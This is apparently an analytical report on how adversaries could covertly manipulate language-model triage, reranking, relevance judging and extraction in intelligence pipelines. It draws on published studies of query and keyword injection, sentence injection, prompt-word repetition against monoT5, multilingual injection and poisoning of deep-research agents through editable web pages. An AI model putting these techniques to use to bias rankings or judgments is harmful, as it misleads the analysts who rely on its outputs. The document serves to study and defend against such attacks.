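# Covert manipulation of language model triage, ranking and entity extraction

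## How language models sort, rank, extract and summarize collected text

Intelligence agencies collect far more news reports, social media posts, intercepted messages and leaked files than their analysts can read. Sorting this material into documents to read, keep for later or drop is called triage. In recent years several agencies have begun to give part of this work to large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can score, rank, translate or summarize documents. Analysts will probably never open the documents that a model ranks low.

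Some of the material comes from people the agency is watching, who can write it with a language model in mind. The most direct method is to include a command, which the model obeys instead of doing its assigned work. Even without a command, a few added sentences or a different choice of words may raise a document's score, keep another document from being displayed, put a wrong date in a database or change what a summary emphasizes. How much this matters depends on how the sorting works and how much of it agencies leave to a model.

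### Which agencies use language models for this

The CIA has been the most forthcoming about its use of AI. On April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help with triage, flag trends for analysts to review and help draft key judgments, with humans still involved. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as written without humans and gives a two-year timetable for putting the coworkers on every platform. Fortune (2024) had already described a ChatGPT-like application at the CIA that draws on public and commercially available data.

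It is harder to tell how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses AI. Its cybersecurity chief described an ambition in September 2026, saying that the agency was looking at AI as a way to triage much more material and that work which takes days or weeks would go "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The best account of current use is *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer and relies on unnamed current and former officials. It reports that AI has helped spy agencies sift large volumes of intelligence, above all in finding intercepts that people had overlooked, and that the NSA uses a model from Anthropic. It also reports that a shortage of chips had kept the CIA and the NSA from testing or using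 the newest versions of ChatGPT. Both agencies declined to comment.

The most concrete case comes from a Pacific deployment in 2024. According to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, a brief that excerpts a longer magazine report, US Marines of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a force of about 2,500, used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign intelligence and warn their superiors of local threats. One of the unit's officers, quoted by Vannevar Labs (2025), said the tool filtered foreign media for mentions of the unit and summarized them, and that officers took the results to commanders about every two weeks. Vannevar Labs sells the tool, so this second account is not independent.

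+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was training a language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. According to The Jerusalem Post, the aim was a chatbot that can answer questions about the people the unit monitors. The evidence from Britain is less specific. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, quotes a 2024 statement by the then heads of the CIA and MI6 that their services used AI for tasks from summarization to finding key information "in a sea of data". For more detail, the campaign group had to piece together leaks, procurement notices and guarded public remarks.

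The public record supports the claim that several services use language models, or plan to, for sifting and summarizing. It contains almost nothing about which models do the ranking, what the cut-offs are or how often a person checks the discarded material. Just Security's July 2026 legal analysis, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, notes that the US government has not disclosed whether it uses retrieval-augmented generation, the common design in which a system searches a collection and the model answers from the results. Extraction seems to be the least documented step. Mallick (2026), a retired Indian general's survey of language models in open-source intelligence, lists converting emails and chat logs into searchable fields among the main benefits, but describes this as something the technology can do, not as a particular agency's practice.

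### One batch through the pipeline

Agencies do not publish diagrams of their systems. Research papers and vendors' guides describe a fairly standard sequence, though, and an invented case shows how it runs. An analyst wants to know which companies supply machine tools to a foreign shipyard. The service holds two million documents, among them these five:

- A: an intercepted invoice that names the supplier and a delivery date
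- B: a chat between two customs brokers about crates bound for the yard
- C: a trade-press article on the yard's expansion
- D: a forum thread about wages at the yard
- E: a press release about charity work, from a trading company that acts as a front for the supplier

First, a fast search component called the retriever cuts two million documents to perhaps a hundred candidates. Older retrievers count the words that the query and document share. Newer ones use embeddings. A model turns each document into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then does the same with the query, and the retriever returns the nearest documents. Just Security illustrates the difference with a search for the organizers of a protest, which can turn up a person whose messages never contain the word "protest". The embedding model reads each document separately,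 usually long before anyone enters a query, and the search uses only the resulting list of numbers, not the text itself. The analyst doesn't see the other 1,999,900 documents, and nothing on the screen shows that they were left out. If invoice A ranks 101st, the later stages will miss it even if they work perfectly.

A reranker then reorders the hundred candidates. It is often a cross-encoder, a smaller model that reads the query and one document together and returns a relevance score. This lets the model weigh each word of the document against the query, which an embedding computed in advance cannot do. But the model has to run again for every pair, so it is practical only for a shortlist. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested rerankers with between 33 million and 770 million parameters on the top hundred results of a word-matching search. They also tested large language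 models as relevance judges, which grade each passage from 0 to 3.

Agencies that triage a stream of incoming posts have no single query to answer, so they need their own scoring scheme. OSINT Combine, a firm that sells open-source intelligence software and training, has published a worked example. An analyst collected about a hundred posts on X that mentioned the European Union and had a model score each one from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, including degree of escalation. Fixed rules turned the scores into priorities. A post was low priority if no score was above 1, medium if one score was 2, and high if any score was 3 or several were 2. Certain combinations, such as "traitor" language aimed at a named politician, made a post critical. The process ends with a decision to ignore, monitor, review or escalate.

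Under rules like these, one point on one dimension separates medium from high, and an analyst short of time may read only what is rated high or critical. Ratings also vary widely without any tampering. When OSINT Combine ran the same rules on the same posts with two commercial models, one flagged 32 percent as high or critical and the other 25 percent. The firm reasonably says that two human analysts would also disagree on borderline cases. But with this much variation, tampering that shifts the ratings of a few posts looks like ordinary noise. OSINT Combine also warns that a model's judgment of source credibility is "effectively a guess", which is a problem when some of the sources are hostile.

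The next task is entity extraction, in which the model reads a document and fills in fields such as supplier, recipient, place and date. A further step, entity resolution, determines whether the supplier on invoice A and the trading company in press release E are the same firm. An analyst who later searches the database sees the extracted fields but not the sentences they came from. If one of the brokers in chat B wrote that the crates should arrive on the 14th provided somebody fixes the crane, the field may hold the date without the condition. In a second example, OSINT Combine gave a model roughly 196,000 leaked messages from the BlackBasta ransomware group. The model picked out likely leaders from their language and how often they appeared, along with other identifiers worth following up. The firm treated all the results as provisional and noted that models tend to give confident exact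 counts that are slightly off.

Finally, a model reads the top few documents, or the extracted rows, and writes a summary. The analyst who reads it no longer sees how much of the source each point took up, what the source hedged, or what it mentioned only once in passing. A commander who hears an officer's briefing on that summary is another step removed from the source.

OSINT Combine insists that people make the final decision, and it advises checking the model's output by hand on the first 100, 500 or 1,000 items before trusting it with the rest. This is a sensible way to catch unintentional errors, but it helps less if an adversary changes their writing after the check ends, or if reviewers look only at the items the model flagged.

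### Four ways to ask a model for a ranking

A language model can rank the five documents in several ways, and the choice of method affects what one hostile document can do to the others. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into four families.

In pointwise ranking, the model scores each document separately against the query, so five documents take five runs. This method often needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, which vendors of closed models may not expose. In pairwise ranking, the model chooses the more relevant of two documents. Comparing every pair takes ten comparisons for five documents and 4,950 for a hundred. In setwise ranking, the model picks the most relevant document from a small set, and this step is repeated until the documents are in order. In listwise ranking, the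 model takes the whole list and outputs a new order in one pass.

Under pointwise ranking, the text of press release E can change only E's own score. To push invoice A down the ranking, E's author has to raise enough other documents above A. Under the other three methods, the model has E's text in its input while it judges A, so E may affect A's place as well as its own. The comparative methods also tend to hide the margin between documents. For example, a listwise model returns an order, so the analyst cannot tell whether A beat E easily or narrowly.

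### Measuring the damage to a ranking

Researchers usually measure the quality of a ranking with nDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. People first grade each document for relevance. Each grade then counts for less the further down the list the document appears, and the total is divided by the total for the best possible order, which gives a number from 0 to 1. In symbols:

DCG = sum over positions *i* of grade(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

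nDCG = DCG of the actual order / DCG of the ideal order

The nDCG@10 version counts only the first ten positions. Suppose a human assessor gives invoice A a 3, chat B a 2, article C a 1, and D and E a 0. The divisors for positions one to five are 1, 1.58, 2, 2.32 and 2.58, so the ideal order, A B C D E, scores 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76. An honest model that swaps B and C scores 4.63, or 97 percent of the ideal. One attack might move the press release to the top, and another might move the invoice to the bottom.

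| Order on screen | DCG | nDCG | Invoice A in the top three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E (ideal) | 4.76 | 1.00 | Yes |
| A C B D E (honest slip) | 4.63 | 0.97 | Yes |
| E A B C D (press release promoted) | 3.32 | 0.70 | Yes |
| B C D E A (invoice buried) | 3.79 | 0.80 | No |

By this measure, promoting the press release does more damage than burying the invoice. For an analyst with time for three documents, the burial is worse, because the invoice answered the question, while the press release takes only a minute to read. Some researchers use a steeper scale that replaces the grade with 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1. On that scale the two attacks score within a thousandth of each other, which still doesn't show that the burial is worse. nDCG is a fair summary of how well a search engine serves its users on average, but a poor guide to whether one particular document stayed high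 enough in the ranking to be read, which is often what an intelligence service cares about.

Yin and colleagues measure how often the model prefers an attacked document and how far nDCG@10 falls. They find that a high attack success rate does not always cause a severe drop in nDCG@10. One reason they give is that an attack may merely swap one irrelevant document for another.

### Covert manipulation and hijacking

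Hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means planting text with a command that replaces the model's assigned task. Mallick describes it as hidden instructions inside open-source content. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues use two forms that earlier researchers devised. One orders the model to name the planted document as the most relevant, and the other redefines relevance to favor that document.

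Covert manipulation is text that shifts a model's scores, rankings, extracted facts or emphasis without telling the model to do anything. Tamber and Lin study this by inserting a query's words into unrelated passages, or unrelated sentences into relevant ones, and measuring how the score changes. They also cite earlier work in which researchers influenced certain rerankers by adding words that echo the reranker's own prompt. This is a borderline case, because the words serve only to affect the reranker but give it no instructions. They count as covert manipulation here, since a filter that searches for instructions would find none.

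Manipulation can be covert in its input, meaning that the document contains no command, or in its output, meaning that the ranking, database row or summary shows no sign of tampering. A hidden command can make only the output covert. If a document tells the model, in text invisible to a human reader, to rank it at the top, the model may return a well-formed list that looks like any other, but anyone who inspects the raw file can find the command. Manipulation can also be covert only in its input. Tamber and Lin built passages of scrambled words with the query added, and some embedding models and rerankers placed these near the top. Such a passage contains no command, but an analyst who opened it would see at once that something was wrong. The hardest case for a defender is an ordinary-looking document, in a plausible place, that contains no instruction and leaves no sign of tampering in the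 output.

### What the attacker may know

Reports of successful attacks are hard to interpret unless they state what access the attacker had. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and can calculate which change of wording will raise a score the most. Yin and colleagues note that the more sophisticated published attacks often depend on such access or on long rounds of trial and error. An adversary could have white-box access to part of a pipeline even if the agency buys a closed language model and runs it on a classified network. Many embedding models and cross-encoders, including those that Tamber and Lin tested, are free to download. If a service builds its retriever from one of them, an adversary could have an exact copy of that stage without knowing anything about the language model.

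Everyone else is a black-box attacker, who can at most submit inputs and read outputs. Some black-box attackers may know the prompt or the scoring criteria. OSINT Combine recommends deriving criteria from published threat models where possible, because such criteria are easier to defend to a superior, but an adversary can read the same publications. Others may know roughly what the analyst's query is. Tamber and Lin find that an attacker needs only the query's key terms, and that a passage written to suit one question often ranks well for similar ones. A target of surveillance is better placed than an ordinary spammer to guess the query. People hiding shipments to a shipyard, for example, have a good idea what analysts are asking.

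Feedback is much harder for a foreign intelligence service to get than for a merchant who wants a higher place in a public shopping assistant. The merchant can edit a page, run the search again and see whether the product moved. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that US classified networks never connect to the public internet, and a foreign service normally cannot see an American analyst's screen. It would have to judge whether the manipulation worked from events such as a cargo arriving without interference, which can happen for many reasons. An adversary without access to the weights, prompt, query or feedback can still test an attack on a public model and hope that the agency's system responds the same way.

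## Three views of how serious the problem is

An adversary who tests an attack on a public model and hopes it will also work on the target's model may achieve a great deal or almost nothing. Computer scientists who study AI search have published evidence for both outcomes. Intelligence officers can offer a third view, that hostile sources have always tried to mislead analysts, who already have methods for dealing with them. Little of this work directly concerns intelligence triage. The computer scientists mostly tested shopping advice and web search, and the best-known books on deception appeared long before anyone used a language model to sort documents.

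### A practical weakness that few people have measured

A retriever or reranker normally scores a document using only its text, with no information about who wrote it or why. The writer therefore controls nearly everything that affects the score.

Tamber and Lin think this weakness is general. They found it in every kind of model they tested, and the larger or more accurate models were mostly no harder to fool. If they are right, an agency can't expect to solve the problem by buying a better model. Their black-box attacks add only one passage to the collection. They call this the conservative case, because an attacker who adds many passages has more chances to succeed.

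*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) explains why defenses against hijacking may not help. If a user asks a search assistant to recommend a camera, an attacker only has to persuade the model that the attacker's camera is the best one. The defenses reviewed in the paper mostly teach models to ignore commands inside documents, but the attacker's text may not contain any commands.

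They also doubt that anyone can say exactly where manipulation begins. Models favor text that closely matches the user's request, and honest site owners have long written such text to rank well in ordinary search. A shop that claims to sell the best and cheapest phones may be lying, but a filter would have to check the claim to know. Similarly, the front company's press release in the shipyard example may use the words an analyst would search for, but many honest companies' press releases use them too.

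Nestaas and colleagues expect these attacks to spread because the incentives create a prisoner's dilemma. In their tests, each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but when several attacked at once, the model recommended all of them less often. A foreign service might not mind that outcome, since it may be content if the analyst learns nothing.

Most of their experiments, however, used explicit commands and assumed that the model had already retrieved the attacker's page. They have less evidence about text without commands, and much of it comes from plugins, add-on tools that a model chooses among by reading their descriptions. Wild exaggeration in these descriptions worked without any command, but ordinary praise did not.

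*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines whether an attacker's text would be retrieved, instead of assuming it would be. It studies programs that run many web searches and write a report with citations, and finds that they often return to the same few pages that anyone can edit, such as Reddit threads. An attacker can add a sentence, only about 13 words long in some tests, to one of those pages without knowing how the user will phrase the question.

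The published figures may be too low. Nestaas and colleagues did not look for the strongest possible attack, and Zhang and colleagues put their planted text at the end of the page, the least favorable place for an attacker.

### Small effects, and the difficulty of being retrieved at all

Merchants have reason to want language models to recommend their products, and a trade has grown up to help them. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing one's own content so that a language model ranks, cites or recommends it more. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested common techniques, such as adopting a more authoritative tone or adding statistics. They found a statistically significant gain in only three of 54 cases and concluded that most of the techniques do not work.

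Puerto and colleagues think earlier researchers were too optimistic because of what they measured. If a researcher counts the words an answer devotes to a document, an edit may look successful even when the model cites the document no earlier than before. Puerto and colleagues instead measured the order of the citations and found that rewording often left it unchanged. When the order did change, some documents rose and others fell, so the average change stayed close to zero. An adversary who rewords a single document to promote it might therefore push it down the list.

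Moving a document to the front of the model's input helped it much more than any rewording did. A document's position depends on the search engine, so traditional search engine optimization still matters more than trying to appeal to the language model.

Zhang and colleagues are more worried overall, but one of their formulas supports this argument. The chance that a planted name turns up in the final report is:

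P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

Exposure means that a search returns the altered page to the program. The last term is the chance of a mention once the page has been returned. Zhang and colleagues identify exposure as the bottleneck. If a planted text sways the model half the time but only one search in fifty returns it, the attack works 1 percent of the time. Exposure could be even rarer in a triage system that passes on a hundred documents out of two million.

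Competition should shrink the effects further. One document can rise in a ranking only if others fall, so if every author uses the same technique, their average gain is zero. Puerto and colleagues found that the gain per author declined as more authors adopted a technique. A technique that works for a lone attacker in an experiment would be much less effective once it became popular.

Puerto and colleagues limit their conclusions to edits that an honest author might make. They regard malicious manipulation as a different problem, which would require tests with an attacker who adapts to the model. The point about retrieval applies only to attempts to promote a document, because an author who wants a document to stay hidden succeeds when the retriever misses it.

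### Ordinary deception, which analysts already know how to handle

Intelligence services have always read material from people who wanted to fool them, including double agents and officials who plant leaks. Text written to manipulate a ranking model could be another form of the same deception. In that case, the remedy is to ask who produced a document, what they wanted and whether anything independent confirms it. The main writers on deception never discussed language models, so this view extends their ideas.

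*Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) divides deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three methods for each. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, has used the scheme to explain propaganda. One of its examples of masking, a method of hiding, is a message that reported a former German chancellor's view that Russia's takeover of Crimea was legitimate but left out the chancellor's posts at Russian state-controlled energy companies. All six methods have counterparts in the shipyard case.

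| Method | What it does | A version in the shipyard case |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides the real by making it invisible | The supplier leaves the yard's name off the invoice |
| Repackaging | Hides the real by disguising it | The brokers discuss the crates as if they held furniture |
| Dazzling | Hides the real by confusing the observer | The supplier circulates many invoices with conflicting dates |
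| Mimicking | Shows the false by imitating something real | The front company writes like an ordinary charitable firm |
| Inventing | Shows the false by creating something new | A bogus trade article names a supplier that does not exist |
| Decoying | Shows the false by diverting attention | A forum post points to a different shipyard |

In triage, hiding the real corresponds to suppression, which keeps a relevant document from the analyst, and showing the false corresponds to promotion, which puts a misleading one in front of them. Enough promoted fakes will also suppress the real invoice by pushing it below the cut-off.

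Richards J. Heuer, who spent 24 years as a CIA operations officer, is the most influential American writer on resisting deception. According to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, one of his last postings in the United States involved teaching counterintelligence and the deception practices of opposing services. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles written for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes his work as still widely influential.

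The book's best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then considers how well each item fits each explanation. An item that fits all of them equally well carries no weight, however striking it is. The press release about charity work is a good example. An honest trading company might publish it, and so might a front that wants to look honest. In terms of probability:

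odds of a front after reading it = odds before × P(release | front) / P(release | honest)

The fraction is close to 1, so the odds hardly move, even though a model ranked the press release first. Heuer also suggests noting how easily somebody could have faked or concealed each item. An analyst should not rule out deception just because there is no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs.

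Some of these habits are official policy in the United States. According to the Belfer Center (2024), Congress passed a law that drew on official findings about the September 11 attacks and the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons. The law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective, timely and based on all available sources. This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose standards ODNI dates to 2007, with revisions in 2015 and 2023.

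One of ICD 203's five broad standards requires analysts to follow nine rules of tradecraft. The first rule on ODNI's list is to properly describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods. Because it covers methods, the rule arguably applies to a ranking model as well as to the documents the model ranks. A later amendment, recorded in ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards.

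Corroboration also makes deception harder. An adversary who writes a press release may have no control over customs records or satellite images. If the adversary has a one-in-five chance of corrupting any one source, and three sources are independent, the chance of corrupting all three is 1 in 125. The sources may be less independent if the same model selected them.

Heuer's own evidence, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), is less comforting. He cites Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Attempts at deception succeeded 91 percent of the time. That rate is probably too high for deception in general, because historians already knew these cases as surprises or deceptions. Most of the deceptions exploited something the target already believed.

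Suspicion can do harm too. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans but dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Heuer therefore doubts that greater alertness helps much, since a suspicious analyst tends to reject whatever doesn't fit existing beliefs. Collecting more information often makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

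People are especially bad at noticing what is missing. In one experiment Heuer describes, some participants received an incomplete diagram of everything that might go wrong with a system, and they failed to notice gaps that should have been easy to see. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter of the 1999 book, warns that people seldom take the absence of evidence into account. This matters for suppression, which leaves the analyst with nothing to examine. Heuer recommends competing hypotheses, devil's advocates and perhaps a dedicated counterdeception staff, but expects only gradual improvement from them.

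Someone who regards covert manipulation as ordinary deception can accept all of this. If adversaries could fool governments so often before computers ranked anything, a language model adds one more way to deceive intelligence services, which already face that danger. Better analysis would then do more good than a special defense for rankings, because it would also help against the other kinds of deception.

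### The factual questions that divide them

The disagreement depends largely on eight questions of fact:

1. Can added text make an irrelevant document score as relevant? Tamber and Lin's case rests on this being true of many kinds of model, including the better ones.
2. Can rewording move a document up a ranked list? Puerto and colleagues found that honest edits rarely do. A determined attacker might manage more.
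3. Can an adversary keep a document from being seen? Heuer's methods help an analyst weigh the evidence at hand, so they are at their weakest if suppression is easy.
4. Can names, dates and places change between a document and a database? An analyst who checks one record against another may be misled if the model extracted the wrong facts.
5. Can planted text change what a summary stresses? Much depends on how often the text would reach the model in the first place.
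6. Are these shifts harder to detect than hijacking? Nestaas and colleagues argue that persuasion can look like honest writing. If analysts or filters can recognize it anyway, existing safeguards may be enough.
7. Which defenses help, and what do they cost? Tamber and Lin report that filters often miss manipulated text, and Zhang and colleagues found no defense that stopped their attack without making the reports worse. The genuine war plans that Whaley's targets dismissed are a reminder that false alarms are costly too.
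8. Do the findings carry over to intelligence work? All four groups of computer scientists ran their main tests on models released in 2024 or earlier. An intelligence service's adversary may also have few rivals writing for the same model, in which case competition would do little to shrink the effects. And corroboration may work less well when a model has chosen which sources the analyst sees.

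## Can added text make an irrelevant document score as relevant?

Added text can often make an irrelevant document score as relevant, but the text that works on a retriever or reranker is mostly different from the text that works on a large language model. The main tests used pointwise scoring, which scores each document separately, so a planted document can change only its own score. Pointwise scoring suits triage because new material keeps arriving and each item needs its own decision.

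### What a similarity score rewards

To measure how close a document's embedding is to the query's, a retriever often treats the two lists of numbers as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The formula doesn't test whether the document answers the query, and unrelated content lowers the score only by turning the document's arrow away from the query's.

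A simplified model shows how small this effect can be. Suppose a document's vector is the average of its sentences' vectors. Sentences on the topic point in the same direction as the query, and the direction for each unrelated subject is at right angles to the query and to every other subject.

| Document | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|
| Three relevant sentences | 1.00 |
| The same, plus one unrelated sentence | 0.95 |
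| The same, plus two sentences on different unrelated subjects | 0.90 |
| Three sentences on one unrelated subject, plus the query once | 0.32 |
| The same, with the query three times | 0.71 |
| Three sentences on three unrelated subjects, plus the query once | 0.50 |

Repeating the query in an irrelevant document raises its score a lot, while adding one unrelated sentence to a relevant document lowers its score by about 5 percent. The score of a document that jumbles many subjects is easier to raise than that of a coherent document on one subject, because sentence vectors that point in many directions have a smaller sum.

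Real embedding models have similar weaknesses, though they don't average sentences this neatly. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and checked which one each retriever scored higher. The retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, documents that repeated the name in the query, and documents that spelled the name exactly as the query did. In the hardest test, one document repeated the name but lacked the answer, and the other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Each of the eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in at most 8 percent of the 250 pairs.

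That comparison was deliberately uneven, since the useless document was short and the useful one was padded. It also shows that enough unrelated text lowers a document's score, which Fayyaz and colleagues call a "pollution effect". The drop is small for one unrelated sentence but can be severe for eight.

### Adding queries, keywords and sentences

Tamber and Lin ran the broadest set of tests. They used queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks (DL19 and DL20) of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The queries come with a collection of 8.8 million short passages that average 58 words.

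Researchers tested three manipulations. Query injection adds the whole query to an unrelated passage, and keyword injection adds only its main words. Sentence injection does the reverse, adding an unrelated sentence to a passage that already scores well. The added sentence relies more on the relevant text around it than on looking relevant itself.

The measure for the five embedding models and four rerankers was how often they ranked the planted passage first or in the top five. For the two language model judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was how often they gave the passage a 3, or at least a 2, on the scale from 0 to 3. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

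| Model | Query once at the start of a random passage | Query three times | Unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage | Unrelated sentence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base, retriever (first / top five) | 0.4 / 1.6 | 17.5 / 42.9 | 2.5 / 34.2 | 6.8 / 59.6 |
| BGE-large, retriever | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 8.7 / 56.3 | 10.7 / 76.3 |
| MonoT5-base, reranker | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 0.4 / 57.3 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
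| MonoT5-large, reranker | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 0.0 / 42.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, judge (3 / at least 2) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.2 / 97.9 | 30.6 / 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 22.6 / 59.5 | 17.6 / 59.8 |

Retrievers and rerankers were vulnerable to repetition. When the query was added three times, MonoT5-base ranked a randomly chosen passage first 29 percent of the time. Adding only keywords put it first 20 percent of the time. Scrambled words were usually easier to promote than real prose, as the simplified model would predict. After three repetitions, BGE-large ranked scrambled passages first in 39 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for real passages.

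Sentence injection rarely got a reranker to place a passage first but often got it into the top five. One likely reason is that the unaltered original was still in the collection and usually ranked above the altered copy. An analyst who reads the top five results would often see both versions.

GPT-4o showed almost the reverse pattern. When relevant passages opened with an unrelated sentence, it scored 53.2 percent of them a 3 and 97.9 percent at least a 2. Adding a second unrelated sentence slightly raised the share of 3s, to 55.7 percent. Query terms in unrelated text had almost no effect on its scores, however often Tamber and Lin repeated them.

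### Why the judges and the rerankers differ

GPT-4o's behavior stems partly from the scoring instructions, which reserve a 3 for a passage that is "dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer". A 2 is for a passage with some answer, possibly "hidden amongst extraneous information". A passage that answers the question but has one stray sentence arguably deserves a 2, so the 97.9 percent figure is not as bad as it looks.

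The 53.2 percent figure is harder to excuse, because a passage that opens with a sentence about something else is not dedicated to the query. But Tamber and Lin started from passages that GPT-4o had scored highest, and most presumably had a 3 before the change. If so, adding the stray sentence lowered the score from 3 in nearly half the cases. Their tables don't include scores for the original passages, so the exact drop is unknown.

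Query injection probably fails on GPT-4o for a related reason. GPT-4o's scores seem to depend heavily on whether a passage contains an answer and only weakly on the surrounding text, and a random passage with a query added still contains no answer. The rerankers' scores depend more on wording shared with the query, which is a good sign of relevance in unmanipulated text but very easy to fake.

GPT-4, an older model, did worse when Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, 2025) tested nine language models as relevance judges. With a basic prompt, it gave a 3 to about 26 percent of random-word passages that contained the query. Two longer prompts reduced the problem, and GPT-4o was largely unaffected. The researchers also added queries to real passages that a search had returned but both human assessors and the model had judged irrelevant.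 This raised scores more often than adding queries to random words, but GPT-4's scores mostly rose only to 1.

The effect of added text depends heavily on how relevant the document already was. Tamber and Lin also found this when they put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had scored 2. GPT-4o then raised 46 percent of them to a 3 and lowered about 6 percent. A language model that ignores query terms in random text may still respond to them in a passage that was already close to the topic.

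This may be why newer judges are still affected. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B on a later TREC collection. Adding the query in English raised the share of passages that the model rated higher than human assessors did, from 22 to 27 percent for GPT-OSS and from 26 to 38 percent for Qwen. Explicit commands in English had a much larger effect, raising the shares to 69 and 54 percent.

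Vo and colleagues also tried the added phrase in seven languages other than English, including Arabic, Russian and Hebrew, and every version raised the share of overrated passages. A front company could therefore write in its own language and still match an analyst's English query.

The form of the query also matters. Most of the TREC queries ask for information, but some collections use claims to be checked as queries. When Tamber and Lin added a scientific claim once to a random passage, Llama rated the passage at least 2 in 25 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent for the TREC queries. MonoT5-large ranked such passages first 85 percent of the time. This makes some sense, since a passage that contains a claim at least asserts it, but inserting a question doesn't provide an answer. An analyst's request for evidence that a particular company supplies the shipyard is closer to a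 claim query.

### Larger models are not reliably safer

An altered relevant passage reached the top five far more often with BGE-large than with the smaller BGE-base. MonoT5-large did better than MonoT5-base on most of the tests in the table but worse on scrambled words with the query added. GPT-4o was better than Llama at ignoring keywords and worse at penalizing stray sentences. Model size is therefore a poor predictor of either weakness, though these results don't suggest that larger models are always weaker.

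Alaofi and colleagues found something similar when they compared how well different judges agreed with people. Judges that agreed more with people also tended to resist added query words better, but the link was loose. With the basic prompt, models agreed well with people but were much more exposed to added query words. An agency that tests a judge only against its analysts' ratings of honest documents could easily miss this weakness.

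Training may matter more than size. The embedding model E5 comes in two versions, only one of which was further trained on examples of relevant passages. The version without that training was more vulnerable to query injection but less vulnerable to sentence injection. Tamber and Lin suggest that noisy training examples may train a model to ignore unrelated sentences. This is plausible, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

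### The attacker has to supply something relevant

For sentence injection, the attacker needs a passage that answers the analyst's question, and a front company has little interest in providing one. The success rates don't account for this drawback.

A language model can make this easier. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write passages that answered each query, then added an unrelated sentence at the start of each. When GPT-4o judged the results, it gave a score of 3 to all of the 200-word versions and 93 percent of the 50-word versions. Grading its own writing may have raised the scores, but these passages also did better than altered passages from the collection on nearly all the retrievers and rerankers. On the reranker RankT5, for example, the 200-word versions ranked first 56 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the altered passages. Tamber and Lin attribute this to the coherence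 of the writing. The comparison is not quite fair, because a newly written passage doesn't have to compete with an unaltered original in the collection.

An adversary could therefore give an accurate, harmless answer that is already public, and add whatever else it wants the analyst to read. When the added sentences were hateful instead of random, GPT-4o gave fewer passages a 3, but still gave 96 percent of them a 2 or higher.

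### From keyword stuffing to fluent sentences

Attacks on ranking are much older than language models. Early search engines relied heavily on counting words, so spammers filled pages with popular search terms. Simple filters could often catch these pages.

Neural rankers made other tricks possible. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces a few important words in a document with synonyms. It sends queries to the target ranker, trains an imitation of it on the results, and uses the imitation to find the words that matter most. A later method, IDEM, leaves the original text alone and adds a generated sentence that connects the document to the query.

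Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, found a weakness in monoT5 that did not depend on the query. MonoT5 reads the query and document inside a short fixed prompt, and its score is the probability that the next word is "true". Repeating one word from that prompt five times at the start of a passage moved it up by an average of 64 places on the base-size model and 15 on the large one. The same word did not help on the largest model, but a different common word raised passages by 42 places. BM25, a standard word-counting method, was unaffected.

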